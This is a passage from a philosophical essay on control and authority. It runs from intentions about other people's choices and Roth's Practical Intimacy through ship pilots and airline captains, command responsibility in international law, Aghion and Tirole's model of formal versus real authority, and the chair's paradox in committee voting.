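The dispatcher's case shows the problem with the longer translation. At nine she tells the driver to take the bridge at noon, and she is sure that he will. By ten there is nothing more for her to do, so she doesn't intend to do anything about it. Yet she still intends that he take the bridge. She won't book the van in for a wash beside the tunnel, and if she heard that the bridge had closed, she would radio him. Her intention is about the van rather than about staying alert, since people form plans about their own alertness when they doubt it,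 and she has no such doubts.

The control condition fails in more ordinary cases. Someone can intend to beat a much stronger chess player even though he thinks he will probably lose. He studies his opponent's openings, turns down a party the night before and plays to win. People can aim at others' free choices in the same way. A woman who wants her old school friends to meet again can book a room, write to everyone and keep the weekend free, knowing that each may say no.

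Some philosophers hold that a person can intend something only if she believes it will happen, so they would say the chess player intends only to try. But his state of mind guides his planning in the way an intention does, so much of this dispute is about the word "intend". To intend something, a person does seem to need to think that she might influence it, which is much less than control. Nobody can intend that the sun shine tomorrow, for example, because there is nothing anyone could do, or refrain from doing, for the sake of it.

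The settle condition is true if it means that an intention settles what the person who has it will aim at. The intention doesn't have to settle what will happen, or what anyone else will aim at. The woman planning the reunion has settled on it as her goal, though her friends are still checking whether they can come. On this reading, Maya's intention that she and Tom have dinner leaves him as free as he was before.

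So Maya can intend that Tom check the desk. But this doesn't yet give her any control over him, because people can intend things that they have little power to bring about.

### A proof about simultaneous choices

There is also a strong sense of "settle" in which one person can't settle what another chooses. The proof comes from the logic of agency that Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu set out in *Facing the Future* (2001). In this logic the future is open. At any moment the world could go on in many ways, which logicians call histories. When an agent makes a choice, it rules out some histories and leaves others. The proof needs one definition and one assumption:

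- *Seeing to it*: B sees to it that *p* if *p* is true in every history that B's choice leaves open, and *p* was false in at least one history that was possible before the choice.
- *Independence*: any choice open to A at a moment is compatible with any choice open to B at that same moment. For each pair of choices, there is a history that contains both.

Suppose the driver reaches a fork at the very moment when the dispatcher can lower a barrier across the tunnel by remote control.

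| | Driver turns left, for the bridge | Driver turns right, for the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher lowers the barrier | Van stays out of the tunnel | Van stays out of the tunnel |
| Dispatcher leaves the barrier up | Van stays out of the tunnel | Van enters the tunnel |

By lowering the barrier, the dispatcher sees to it that the van stays out of the tunnel. By turning left, the driver sees to it too. But she can't see to it that *he* sees to it, because he might turn right and meet the barrier. The proof shows that this is true in general:

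1. Suppose A makes a choice *a* that guarantees that B sees to it that *p*.
2. Take any choice *b* that is open to B at that moment. By independence, some history contains both *a* and *b*.
3. Since that history contains *a*, B sees to it that *p* in it. B's choice in that history is *b*, so *b* guarantees *p*.
4. The same reasoning applies to every choice open to B, so all of them guarantee *p*.
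5. B has to make one of these choices, so *p* was settled before either of them chose. But then *p* wasn't false in any possible history, and B doesn't see to it that *p* after all. So A can't make a choice like *a*.

The proof relies on independence, which is plausible only for simultaneous choices. The dispatcher can't remove one of the driver's options at the instant he takes it, but she can remove it earlier. If she lowers the barrier a minute before he reaches the fork, she guarantees that the van will stay out of the tunnel, whatever he does next. Under the definition, he doesn't see to it that the van stays out, because by the time he chooses, it can't enter. Some logicians use a looser definition, which requires only that B's choice leave *p* true. On that definition he does see to it, but he also sees to anything that is necessarily true, such as that two and two make four.

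Sally's driving lesson has the same structure. Her instructor was ready to take over, so the car was bound to go right, and by the stricter definition Sally doesn't see to it that the car goes right. She does see to it that she steers it there herself, because the instructor can guarantee where the car goes but not that Sally steers it.

The proof is also limited to guaranteed control over a choice that someone else is making at the same time, so it doesn't apply to a dispatcher who gets her way nine times in ten. It doesn't apply to Diana and her thirty-year plan either, because a deterministic universe has only one history. Maya doesn't need a guarantee. She speaks before Tom chooses, so she needs him to treat where to look as a question she has already answered.

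### Acting on someone else's intention

Roth thinks that one person often decides what another will do. Suppose it is a friend's birthday and the two of you have agreed that she will choose where to eat. She decides on an Indian restaurant, and you both go. If you had considered the merits of Indian food and then made up your own mind to go, she would have made only a suggestion, not a decision.

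Roth compares this with what happens inside one person. A man decides in the morning to go for a bicycle ride, and in the afternoon he gets on his bicycle without having to decide again. If he had to, his decision that morning wouldn't have settled anything. Roth calls deciding again "re-issuing" the intention. Individualism is his name for the view that one person can act on another's intention only by re-issuing it. His own view, which he calls Practical Intimacy, is that a person can take up someone else's intention and act on it without re-issuing it. Memory preserves the man's intention until the afternoon, and words can pass an intention from one person to another.

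Tom still has his own intention to search the bookshelf, but he formed it without weighing the reasons for and against looking there, because Maya had done that. She can also correct him about what he is doing. If he starts on the wrong shelf, she can tell him that it isn't the one she meant. If someone asked why he was looking there, he would soon have to say that Maya knew.

Roth also claims that a person can act for a reason he doesn't know. A driver in an unfamiliar city is trying to get to a conference, and his passenger, who has studied the route, tells him to turn left. The point of the turn is to get onto Dunedin and from there to High Street. The driver doesn't know this, but Roth holds that he still turns left for that reason. Roth compares the driver to someone who moves a sofa to clear a path for a new fridge. She thinks only about the sofa while pushing it, but she is moving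 it because of the fridge.

One could object that the driver turns left simply because his guide told him to. Roth answers that it takes something like elite military training to follow instructions for that reason alone. An ordinary driver would ask whether the guide was sure if they seemed to be going the wrong way. This is true, but it may be because he turns left on the assumption that the guide knows the way, and signs that they are lost are evidence that she doesn't. The woman with the sofa once had the fridge in mind, but the driver has never heard of Dunedin, so it is easier to accept that he acts on his guide's decision than that he acts for reasons he has never had.

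Practical Intimacy could seem to let one person dictate what the others do. Velleman had noted that one person can decide for a group if the others will do whatever she says, but he thought that they wouldn't then be acting together. Roth replies that authority can be weaker than this. If the Indian restaurant turns out to be closed, either friend can drop the plan. One friend can also settle things for the other, for example by deciding that they will both go by bus. In the office, Tom can tell Maya that the cabinet is locked and that he is going on to the bookshelf, and she will take this as settled.

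### Whether two people's agency can become intertwined

Story builds a general account of directives on Roth's idea. Story thinks that a directive normally tells the recipient what the speaker intends for him, and that the recipient then takes up that intention. This is simpler than the view of most philosophers, who have thought of an order or request as a way of giving someone a reason. In the most popular version of that view, by the philosopher of law Joseph Raz, an order gives its recipient a "protected reason", which is a reason to do what the order says combined with a reason not to act on certain other considerations.

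One argument for this is that it explains why directives are useful. Maya knows more than Tom about where the document might be, and it would waste time to explain everything she knows so that he could work out where to look. Another argument starts from the director's side. The owner of a lawn-mowing business thinks about which lawn her employees will mow tomorrow much as she would think about which lawn to mow herself, and she expects to answer for the result. Story also gives the example of a small boy who looks both ways before crossing the road because his mother tells him to, though he may not understand why and may not have the concept of a reason at all.

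Story concludes that when one person directs another, their agency becomes intertwined. Maya's intentions and reasons guide what Tom does, so the search is her activity as well as his, and nobody can sharply separate what she is doing from what he is doing.

That last claim goes too far. Suppose Maya remembers, halfway through the call, that she has a copy of the document at home. Tom will keep looking until she tells him. She no longer intends that he search the desk, but he still intends to search it, so there must be two intentions. They came from the same piece of thinking and usually match, but when they differ, it is quite clear which belongs to whom.

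A more modest view keeps most of the appeal of Story's. A vicarious action is one done on behalf of someone else, the principal. On this view it has two explanations, one in the reasons of the person who does it and one in the principal's reasons. In Story's example, a soldier guards a door because he wants his pay, and his commander has posted him there as part of a larger operation. The soldier doesn't care about the operation, but it makes sense to say that his guarding is for the sake of the operation and fails if it doesn't help. Story cites the philosopher Matthew Hanser, who holds that a commander's purpose belongs to a subordinate's act if that purpose explains, in the normal way, why the act took place.

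This allows for two people with two separate sets of reasons. It also covers cases that fit Story's account poorly. He admits that a sadistic drill sergeant might order a recruit to do something while hoping and intending that the recruit will fail. This order is a directive, but it doesn't pass on an intention that the recruit succeed. The sergeant's reasons can still explain it, since he wants to humiliate the recruit.

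Neither view implies that the director can get the other person to do whatever she likes. Story says that recipients take up intentions only within limits. An employee won't jump off a cliff just because his employer tells him to, and if he is delivering a parcel and passes someone who needs urgent help, he should leave the parcel. Within those limits, he doesn't stop to consider whether to comply. So what the director can get the recipient to do depends on where the recipient sets the limits.

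### Control over the purpose of an act

In *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability* (2022), Saba Bazargan-Forward claims that a person who decides for someone else has a special kind of control over the purpose of what that other person does. Olle Blomberg criticises this claim in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (2024). In the main example, as Blomberg describes it, an athlete called Contender hires Goon to injure her rival, Victim, before an Olympic event. Goon promises to do it, and does.

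According to Bazargan-Forward, the promise gives Goon a protected reason to injure Victim and divides the work between Goon and Contender. Contender's role is to reason about what Goon should do, and Goon's is to carry out her conclusion. Her reasons therefore fix the purpose of his act, which is to help her win, even if he doesn't know why she wants Victim out of the way. Bazargan-Forward calls this control "constitutive" because Contender's reasons make it true that the act has this purpose, rather than causing it to, just as keeping a promise makes it true that one no longer owes anything, however far away the other person is.

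If this is right, Contender can change the purpose of the attack even after she can no longer reach Goon. Suppose she learns that someone will try to kill Victim if Victim competes, and that Victim refuses to take the threat seriously. Contender now wants Victim out of the event to save her life. On Bazargan-Forward's view, the purpose of Goon's attack changes at once, without any communication between them. The attack would have Contender's purpose even if Goon had forgotten his promise and attacked Victim for his own reasons, as long as the promise was still in force and he did what he had promised. Contender would also be accountable for the attack's having that purpose.

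Blomberg thinks this is partly right. If Victim wanted to know why someone had injured her, she would look past Goon to Contender, who hired him. But suppose Goon attacked Victim because she had insulted him in the street, without knowing that she was the person he had promised to attack. Contender's reasons would then play no part in explaining the attack.

Bazargan-Forward supports his view by comparing two people who divide the work of deciding and acting with one person who decides now and acts later. Blomberg uses the same comparison to argue against him. In Blomberg's example, a man decides to go to the gym next week because exercise helps him sleep, and then forgets his decision. The following week he sees a poster of a muscular man and goes to the gym to look like that. He does what he had decided to do, but improving his sleep isn't the purpose of his exercise, because that earlier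 reason played no part in his going.

Blomberg also doubts that anyone can change the purpose of an act from a distance. Suppose someone with a grudge against his neighbour throws a stone at the neighbour's kitchen window. While the stone is in the air, he sees that the kitchen is on fire. He can't now turn the throw into an attempt to raise the alarm, even if the crash does alert his neighbour. And if Contender could change the purpose of the attack without affecting anything, it is unclear why she couldn't do so after the attack and before the trial. Blomberg thinks her reasons must cause the act in order to give it a purpose, and so constitutive control requires causal control.

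Bazargan-Forward could say that an act's purpose depends on the decider's reasons at the time of the act. The purpose then couldn't change between the act and the trial. But this wouldn't help him with the harder case, the attack over an insult.

Even if constitutive control exists, "control" is a strange name for it. When Contender changes her mind, Goon still walks down the same street and strikes the same blow. A judge might think differently of her, but she hasn't brought anything Goon does into a state she wants. Earlier, she could have done so by sending him after another rival or telling him to stay at home.

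### The search, step by step

Tom didn't know where the document was, so he probably wouldn't have started with the cabinet if Maya hadn't told him to. She could have sent him to the bookshelf first, and he would have gone. He told her what he found, and she used this to decide where to send him next. So she had what a controller needs, including feedback, although she didn't control every feature of what he did.

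| What Maya says | What she settles | What she leaves to Tom | Whether she can correct him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the filing cabinet | Where he looks first | Which drawer he opens first, and how carefully he looks | Yes, if he tells her what he sees |
| Check the bookshelf, then my desk | Where he looks next | The same details | Yes, if he tells her what he sees |
| Scan it and email it to me | That he sends her a copy | When he does it and which scanner he uses | No, once he has hung up |

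Practical Intimacy fits the first two rows well. Tom goes to the cabinet without considering whether it is a sensible place to look. If Maya had told him to force the lock on the manager's drawer, he would have stopped to think, and the decision would have been his again. He might still have forced the lock, but he would have re-issued her intention rather than simply acting on it.

Bazargan-Forward and Blomberg differ in the last row. Suppose Maya asked for the document because an auditor needed it. After Tom hangs up, she notices that it would embarrass a rival and decides to use it for that instead. If her reasons at each moment fix the purpose of what Tom does for her, then as he scans the document he is now helping to embarrass the rival. On Blomberg's view he is still helping with the audit, because she asked him for that reason and he is scanning because she asked. What she does with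 the document later is her own act. Blomberg's answer is better because nothing about Tom has changed, including what Maya has done to him.

She has also lost control of the scanning itself. Until he hung up, she could redirect him as a pilot redirects a drone, which gave her a good deal of control over where he looked, although she is his colleague and not his boss. If she decides now that she doesn't want a copy, he will send one anyway. To regain control, she has to ring him again, and he has to answer.

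## What it is to be in charge

Maya directed Tom's search of the office, but she wasn't in charge of him. If he had gone home halfway through the call, she would have had no right to reprimand him, and if he had broken the scanner, nobody would have asked her to explain. By contrast, the dispatcher can reprimand her driver for taking the high street, and when a parcel is late, the owner of the firm will want the dispatcher to explain, even if the driver chose the route.

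### Five questions

Suppose a customer whose parcel hasn't arrived rings the firm and asks who is in charge. He could be asking any of five things:

- Who has the right to decide which way the van goes?
- Whose choice of route did the van follow?
- Who did the driving?
- Who could have stopped the van?
- Who must answer for the delay?

Suppose a dispatcher told a driver to take the bridge, but he took the high street and got stuck behind a parade. The dispatcher had the right to choose the route, but the van went the way the driver chose, and he drove it. The owner could have stopped the van by calling him and cancelling the delivery. The dispatcher must answer to the owner for the delay, even though the driver ignored her instruction.

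The dispatcher was still in charge of the van because her position in the firm gave her a right to direct the drivers and a duty to answer for what they did.

Neither the right nor the duty is enough on its own to put someone in charge. The customer may have a right to tell the driver to leave the parcel with a neighbour, but he isn't in charge of the driver, because it isn't his job to see that the deliveries go well. The driver's father may have promised to pay for any damage to the van, but he has no say in where it goes.

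A person in charge can have very little control. A new teacher whose class throws paper at him all afternoon is still in charge of the class, which is why parents complain to him about the noise. One popular girl in the back row may be able to quieten the others or set them off with a look. She has much more control over the class than he does, but nobody would blame her for the disorder, because keeping order isn't her job.

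Philip Streatfield, who wrote a book about managing at the drug company SmithKline Beecham, thinks managers face a paradox. They are expected to be "in control" but have to live with being "in control" and "not in control" at the same time. Much of the paradox goes away if being "in control" means being in charge. A manager can have the right to direct a sales campaign, and a duty to answer for it, while a competitor's next move determines whether it works.

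A title doesn't put someone in charge if the rights and duties belong to someone else. The former American president William Howard Taft wrote in *The Presidency* (1916) that a king in a parliamentary government "reigns but does not rule". The premier is in charge of the government, because he and his cabinet control the legislation and he has to defend it in parliament. The king follows the premier's recommendations and signs the laws, which in practice he has no right to refuse.

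Someone who takes charge without holding a position acquires one of a sort if others do as she says. After a road accident, a passer-by may start telling people to ring for an ambulance and stop the traffic. If they do, she can't leave partway through without telling anyone, and people will ask her what happened. Her position depends entirely on the others going along with it, whereas a teacher is still the teacher even if everyone ignores her.

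### A ship with two people on the bridge

A maritime pilot is an expert on the local tides and sandbanks who boards a ship to guide it through a harbour or channel. He doesn't belong to the crew, but he usually tells the helmsman how far to turn the wheel and the officers how fast to run the engines, while the ship's master, or captain, looks on.

Descriptions of the pilot's job seem to conflict. According to shipinspection.eu's *What is a pilot's legal status in relation to the master*, the pilot is an adviser everywhere except the Panama Canal, and has neither command nor navigational control. The traditional entry in the ship's records is "To Master's Orders and Pilot's Advice". But *Pilotage & Master-Pilot Relationship* says the pilot may take control of the ship's navigation, although this doesn't relieve the master of his duties. The descriptions conflict mostly because they answer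 different questions. The ship follows the pilot's choices, and it would be odd to call an instruction "advice" when the helmsman carries it out at once, but it is advice in the sense that the master has the right to reject it.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set out the usual arrangement in *Recommendations on training and certification and on operational procedures for maritime pilots* (2004). The pilot's presence "does not relieve the master or officer in charge of the navigational watch" of their duties for the ship's safety. The master and officers must support the pilot and monitor the pilot's actions at all times. Some countries have made these recommendations law, as South Africa did in its *Merchant Shipping (Training, Certification and Safe Manning) Regulations, 2021*.

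The master's best chance to use his right to overrule the pilot comes early. The UK P&I Club's *International Best Practices for Maritime Pilotage*, a ship insurer's guide, advises the master and pilot to compare their plans and agree on one before the ship is committed to the passage. The master shouldn't commit the ship until he is satisfied. The pilot has a veto at this stage too, since the IMO gives him the right to refuse a ship that would endanger navigation or the environment. Once a large ship is in a narrow channel, the master can still overrule the pilot, but he has much less control because he can't easily turn round and may not know where the sandbanks are.

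If the ship runs aground, the master will have to answer for it, even if the pilot's choices put it there. The pilot often won't have to, or not to the same extent. *Pilotage & Master-Pilot Relationship* mentions pilots' "lack of accountability" and notes that their associations are generally immune from liability for what their members do.

### The Panama Canal

Under Article 99 of the Panama Canal Authority's *Agreement No. 360* (2019), a pilot in the canal "shall have control of the navigation and movement of the vessel", rather than only a right to advise. The crew remain responsible for running the ship, good seamanship, and carrying out the pilot's orders correctly and on time.

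The master and the pilot have almost swapped their usual roles. The master or a qualified officer has to stay on the bridge to tell the pilot how the ship handles and make sure the crew obey the pilot promptly. The pilot also directs the tugs and the locomotives that tow ships through some of the locks. The pilot is in charge of where the ship goes, but the master remains in charge of the ship in other respects.

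"Control" in Article 99 means authority, as it does in the military definition that Chin and colleagues quote. A regulation can give the pilot a right to direct the ship, but it can't make the engines respond or the helmsman listen, so the article also puts duties on the crew. Maritime Professional (2013) reported that several masters had been reluctant to let trainee pilots manoeuvre their ships under the supervision of qualified ones. The Canal responded by reminding masters of the rule then in force, which gave the pilot the same control as Article 99. The reminder was needed because the right to direct the ship had not brought the ability to do so.

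### The pilot in command of an aircraft

Aviation uses the word "pilot" differently. Under *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a US federal rule in the eCFR, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. The rule gives the same person both the right to decide and the duty to answer for the decision. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may break the other flight rules as far as the emergency demands, but must send the aviation authorities a written report if they ask for one.

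A pilot can be in command without flying the plane. On an airliner, the captain and the first officer commonly take turns at the controls, and the captain is in command throughout. The captain also doesn't have to be able to do every crew member's job. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives an airline's pilot in command full authority over the other crew members "whether or not he holds valid certificates" for their duties. When airliners carried flight engineers, a captain could command an engineer whose work he wasn't qualified to do.

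A person is in command partly because someone has designated them. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes the official definition, which requires that the person "has been designated as pilot in command before or during the flight". A hijacker with a gun may have more control than the captain over where the plane goes, but no one has designated him, and nobody on the ground would treat him as having taken over the captain's job. The captain still has final authority but lacks final control, because the hijacker can override him.

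### A position that several people hold

Sometimes several people are in charge together. Suppose a goods train carrying chemicals derails at the edge of a town. The fire service, the police and an environmental agency all arrive, each with its own legal powers and chief. Under the Incident Command System, which American emergency services use, the chiefs can form a unified command. They share the role of incident commander, work from one command post, and direct everyone through one staff and one plan.

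The chiefs have to agree on a plan before anyone acts on it, whereas either person using the staircase lamp with two switches can turn it on or off without asking the other. A chief who won't agree can hold up the plan but can't issue a different one on behalf of them all. So a firefighter doesn't get opposite orders from her own chief and the police. Each chief also keeps authority over their own agency and remains accountable to it.

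The five questions get different answers in each of these cases:

| Case | Right to decide | Choice carried out | Who does the work | Who can stop it | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship with a pilot, in most ports | Master | Usually the pilot's | Crew | Master | Master |
| Ship in the Panama Canal | Pilot, over its movement | Pilot's | Crew | Pilot | Crew, for seamanship and for carrying out orders |
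| Airliner with the first officer flying | Captain | Usually the first officer's, in handling the plane | First officer | Captain | Captain |
| Unified command | The chiefs together | The agreed plan | Members of every agency | The chiefs | Each chief, to his or her own agency |

### Barnard and Simon on accepting orders

In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, defined authority as a feature of a communication. An order has authority for a person if he accepts it as governing what he does. Barnard thought people accept an order only if they understand it, can carry it out, and believe it fits both the organisation's purpose and their own interests. If a driver ignores a dispatcher's order, the order has no authority for him, whatever the dispatcher's job title.

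Each person has what Barnard called a "zone of indifference", the range of orders they will follow without asking whether they should. Good pay and working conditions can widen it.

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon took up the idea and called it the "zone of acceptance". *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) quotes his 1951 definition, in which a boss exercises authority over a worker if the worker lets the boss choose what he does. The worker will generally accept the boss's choice only if it falls within a certain set of actions. The driver's zone contains the bridge and the tunnel. The ring road is on the edge, since he goes there only half the times she asks, and the high street is outside.

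The zone of acceptance describes how far one person can control another by giving orders, and it explains why an employer may pay for a wide zone before knowing which orders she will want to give. It doesn't adequately describe the right to give orders, because an order can remain valid when someone refuses it. Suppose a referee sends a footballer off and he refuses to leave the pitch. The referee can abandon the match because of it, and the league can ban the player for longer than if he had walked. They are entitled to do this because his refusal did not cancel the order's authority, so he disobeyed a valid order.

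Barnard can reply that the referee's right depends on the league, the clubs and the other players, who treat referees' decisions as binding, even if it doesn't depend on this player. If players had ignored referees for years and no league had ever done anything about it, a red card would carry no authority. H. L. A. Hart similarly held that a law can be valid even though people break it, as long as they generally obey the legal system it belongs to.

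This seems right, but it gives up Barnard's original claim about single orders. The acceptance that matters can also come from people who never receive the orders. If a whole crew mutinies in mid-ocean, the master keeps his authority because the shipowners and the courts ashore still recognise it. The passer-by at the accident has no such backing, so she stops being in charge when the bystanders stop listening to her. Barnard's account therefore fits her much better than it fits the executives he was writing about.

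*Incorporating the contrary*, an article on Barnard's sociology, argues that his aim was political and that he set up his concepts to justify the dominance of formal organisations, even though his theory seems to put power in the hands of subordinates. A theory of consent might serve that purpose, since it allows a manager to describe every order his workers follow as one they have freely accepted. But a driver who needs his wages may follow an order without thinking that the dispatcher had any right to give it. This is a second reason to distinguish the right to command from success in commanding.

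### Formal and real authority

Orders can also fail to reflect the wishes of the person who gives them. A manager may sign whatever her staff put in front of her. The economists Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". They built a model to show how a superior can have formal authority while a subordinate who knows more has real authority.

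Suppose the owner of the delivery firm wants a site for a new depot and has asked a manager to look for one. Most of the many possible sites would be disastrous. One would suit her best, and one would suit him best, perhaps because he lives nearby. Each investigates and learns either everything about the sites or nothing. Anyone who learns nothing would rather have no depot than pick a site blindly. The owner has the formal authority, so if she is informed, she picks the site she likes best. If only the manager is informed, he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because in the model his favourite never loses her money.

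Say the owner becomes informed with probability 0.3 and the manager with probability 0.8, independently of each other.

| | Manager informed (0.8) | Manager not informed (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner informed (0.3) | 0.24: she chooses | 0.06: she chooses |
| Owner not informed (0.7) | 0.56: he chooses and she approves | 0.14: nobody can choose |

The owner signs every decision, but she makes the choice 30 percent of the time and the manager makes it 56 percent of the time. In the other 14 percent, neither is informed and the firm builds nothing.

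An observer might easily miss how much real authority the manager has. Suppose the same site is best for both of them with probability 0.6. The owner then overrules him only if both are informed (probability 0.24) and they disagree (probability 0.4), which happens slightly less than one time in ten. If the owner knew nothing, she would never overrule him. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but warn that subordinates may not make proposals they expect their superiors to reject.

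The owner also gets her favourite site more often than she chooses it. She gets it whenever she is informed, and in six out of ten cases where he chooses, so the total is 0.3 + 0.56 × 0.6, or about 64 percent. More than half of this comes from the luck of wanting the same site he does. That luck doesn't give her control over the choice, just as a driver who loves the bridge doesn't give the dispatcher control by driving over it.

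Her formal authority still has some effect. If she gave the manager the right to decide, he would choose whenever he was informed, which is 80 percent of the time, and she would choose only in the 6 percent of cases where she alone was informed. The right to decide therefore affects who chooses only in the 24 percent of cases where both are informed.

### Why a superior might want to know less

It would seem that the owner should investigate more. But the manager does his research because he hopes to get the site he wants, and the more she knows, the less likely he is to get it. Write *E* for the probability that the owner is informed, *e* for the probability that the manager is, *B* for her profit from her favourite site, and α for the probability that they favour the same one. If they favour different sites, suppose that his brings her nothing. Before she pays for her own research, her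 expected profit is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

A higher *E* raises this directly but also lowers *e*, because the manager benefits from his research only with probability 1 − *E*.

Suppose *B* is £100,000 and α is 0.6. With the figures above, the owner's expected profit is £63,600. She could double her chance of being informed to 0.6 by spending another £10,000 on research. If the manager kept working as hard as before, her expected profit would rise to £79,200, so the extra research looks well worth the money.

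But the manager can see this too, and he won't go on working as hard. Suppose the cost of his effort rises with its square, which makes *e* proportional to 1 − *E*. If he expects her to be informed with probability 0.6, he will let his own chance of being informed fall from 0.8 to about 0.46. Her expected profit will be about £71,000, or £61,000 after paying for the research, which is £2,600 less than she started with. She would do better to promise not to check on him, but he has no reason to believe the promise, since checking would leave her better off whether he worked hard or not.

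The owner can solve this problem by taking on so many other managers that finding the time to check on this one might cost her £35,000 instead of £10,000. Checking would then lose her money however hard he worked, so he can rely on her not doing it and keep his own chance of being informed at 0.8. Aghion and Tirole find that the best organisations in their model are always overloaded, meaning that the superior has so many subordinates that one more would lose her money if it didn't also make the others work harder. They add that she can't get the same result by saying she will spend her afternoons playing golf, because nothing stops her from coming back early.

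The argument doesn't apply to every kind of work. The manager's job is to find something out, and checking discourages him because it makes his findings matter less. If his job were to keep honest accounts, everyone would know in advance what he ought to do, and more checking would make him behave better. The result also depends on the assumption that none of his proposals can hurt the owner. Aghion and Tirole point out that if a proposal could hurt her, she might use her formal authority to make him show, before she signed, that he wasn't proposing the harmful one. She could then have some real influence on the choice without knowing which site was best.

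The ship's master is often in the owner's position. He has the right to overrule the pilot but doesn't know the channel, so he lets the pilot's choices stand. He is more likely to do this when time is short. In another version of the model, a superior with less time before a project goes out of date investigates less and approves more readily. A master in a narrow channel has minutes at most, so he has good reason to settle the plan beforehand.

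### Commanders who can prevent or punish

If one party has formal authority and another has real authority, it is unclear which of them should answer for the result. Aghion and Tirole report a growing view among lawyers that real authority should count. On this view, courts should hold a parent company with few subsidiaries more liable for the damage one of them causes, because it is more likely to know what each of them is doing.

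International criminal law goes further with military commanders. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish his subordinates' war crimes if he knew or had reason to know about the crimes and had "effective control" over the subordinates. In 2001, appeal judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia explained effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct. The case concerned Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards had killed and tortured prisoners in 1992.

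Under this test, a formal title is neither necessary nor sufficient for being in charge. Zdravko Mucić argued that nobody had formally appointed him commander of the camp for the period in question. The tribunal still convicted him, because he had in fact run the camp and had authority over the guards. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated forces in the area and later commanded a tactical group, because the prosecution hadn't proved that he had command and control over the camp. The prosecutors argued that substantial influence over the guards should be enough, but the appeal judges disagreed.

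"Effective control" is a narrower ability than control as Dennett defined it. A commander has it if he could have stopped his soldiers from committing the crime or punished them for it, even if he couldn't get them to do whatever he wanted. If he could only have punished them, he may have had no control over the crime itself, although soldiers who expect punishment are less likely to commit one. The test is more about who can stop something than about whose choice is carried out.

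Position still matters under this test. A stronger force camped across the valley from Čelebići might have been able to stop the guards at gunpoint, but that wouldn't have made its officers the guards' commanders. The test requires a relationship of superior and subordinate, even if it is unwritten. The court found one in Mucić's case much as one would with the passer-by at the accident, by looking at whom people treated as in charge.

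A commander's duties also depend on what he is able to do. In 2016, judges at the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba over crimes that his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. His position as their commander wasn't in doubt. But two years later a majority of the appeal judges acquitted him, partly because they found that the trial judges hadn't taken enough account of how hard it was for him to investigate and prosecute his soldiers' crimes from another country.

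## Who controls what a group does

Bemba's troops were in another country, but a person in charge can fail to get what she wants even when the whole group is in the same room and follows the rules.

### The chair who gets her worst result

Suppose the owner of the delivery firm leaves the choice of a new depot to a committee of three: a chair, Beth and Colin. They can build by the airport (*a*), the bus station (*b*) or the canal (*c*). Each casts one vote, all at the same time, and the site with the most votes wins. If there is a three-way tie, the chair's vote decides. Everyone knows what the others want:

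| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Beth | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| Colin | *c* | *a* | *b* |

If they all vote for their favourites, there is a three-way tie and the chair gets the airport. But Robin Farquharson showed in *Theory of Voting* (1969) that she does much worse if everyone votes strategically. Granic and Wagner (2018), in *Where Power Resides in Committees*, go through the reasoning:

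1. The chair votes for *a*. If Beth and Colin vote for the same site, her vote changes nothing. If they vote for different sites, whatever she votes for wins. So she never does worse by voting for her favourite.
2. Colin can predict this. With the chair's vote on *a*, another site can win only if he and Beth both vote for it. He won't help *b*, his last choice. If he votes for *c*, he gets *c* if Beth joins him and *a* if she doesn't. If he votes for *a*, he gets *a* for certain. Since he prefers *c* to *a*, he votes for *c*.
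3. Beth can predict both of their votes. If she votes for *b*, there is a three-way tie and *a* wins, which is her last choice. If she votes for *c*, it wins by two votes to one. So she votes for *c*.

The depot goes by the canal, which is the chair's last choice. Her casting vote hurts her because it makes her own vote easy to predict and gives the other two a reason to combine against her. She would do better to give it away, since whoever has it gets their last choice. If Beth had it, she would vote for the bus station, and Colin would join the chair in voting for the airport, Beth's last choice, to stop her. If Colin had it, he would vote for the canal, and the chair would join Beth in voting for the bus station, his last choice.

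The chair could promise to vote for the bus station, which is her second choice and would win with Beth's support. But Beth has no reason to trust her, because if Beth voted for the bus station and Colin voted for the canal, the chair could get the airport by breaking her promise.

Colin comes closer than the chair to controlling the choice. If his favourite were the airport, he could vote with the chair and get it. If it were the bus station, Beth would vote with him. So he can get whichever site he likes best, although he has no special rights and doesn't control the chair's vote. This depends on Beth's dislike of the airport and on his own second choice. If he preferred the bus station to the airport, he and Beth would both want to stop the chair, but each would hope that the other gave way.

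The prediction also depends on how people reason about one another. Suppose the chair and Colin vote for the airport and Beth votes for the bus station. The airport wins, and nobody can get a better result by changing only their own vote. Alós-Ferrer (2022) shows in *The Trembling Chairman Paradox* that this outcome and the paradoxical one both pass a standard test of stability, in which each voter has a tiny chance of voting by mistake. Only the paradoxical outcome passes a stricter test, in which voters are much less likely to make mistakes that harm them more. The chair may also do better if the others don't know what she wants. Granic finds in *The Bayesian chair voting game* that she then gets her favourite outcome in some equilibria, and that people in a laboratory voted much as the theory predicts.

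### What people do when they play the chair's game

Granic and Wagner had 96 people at the University of Konstanz play the original game for real money, four times each and never with the same partners twice. In one version, players received €17 if their favourite won, €12 for their second choice and €7 for their last. The theory predicts that the chair's favourite will never win, but it won 56 percent of the votes, and her last choice won 40 percent. In a second experiment, the figures were 48 and 45 percent.

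Chairs seldom won by breaking ties. In the first experiment, 79 percent of their wins came when at least one other player voted for the chair's favourite. That player was usually the one in Colin's position, who voted this way 43 percent of the time and lost about €4 on average by doing so. Players in Beth's position, for whom the chair's favourite was the worst result, voted for it only 6 percent of the time.

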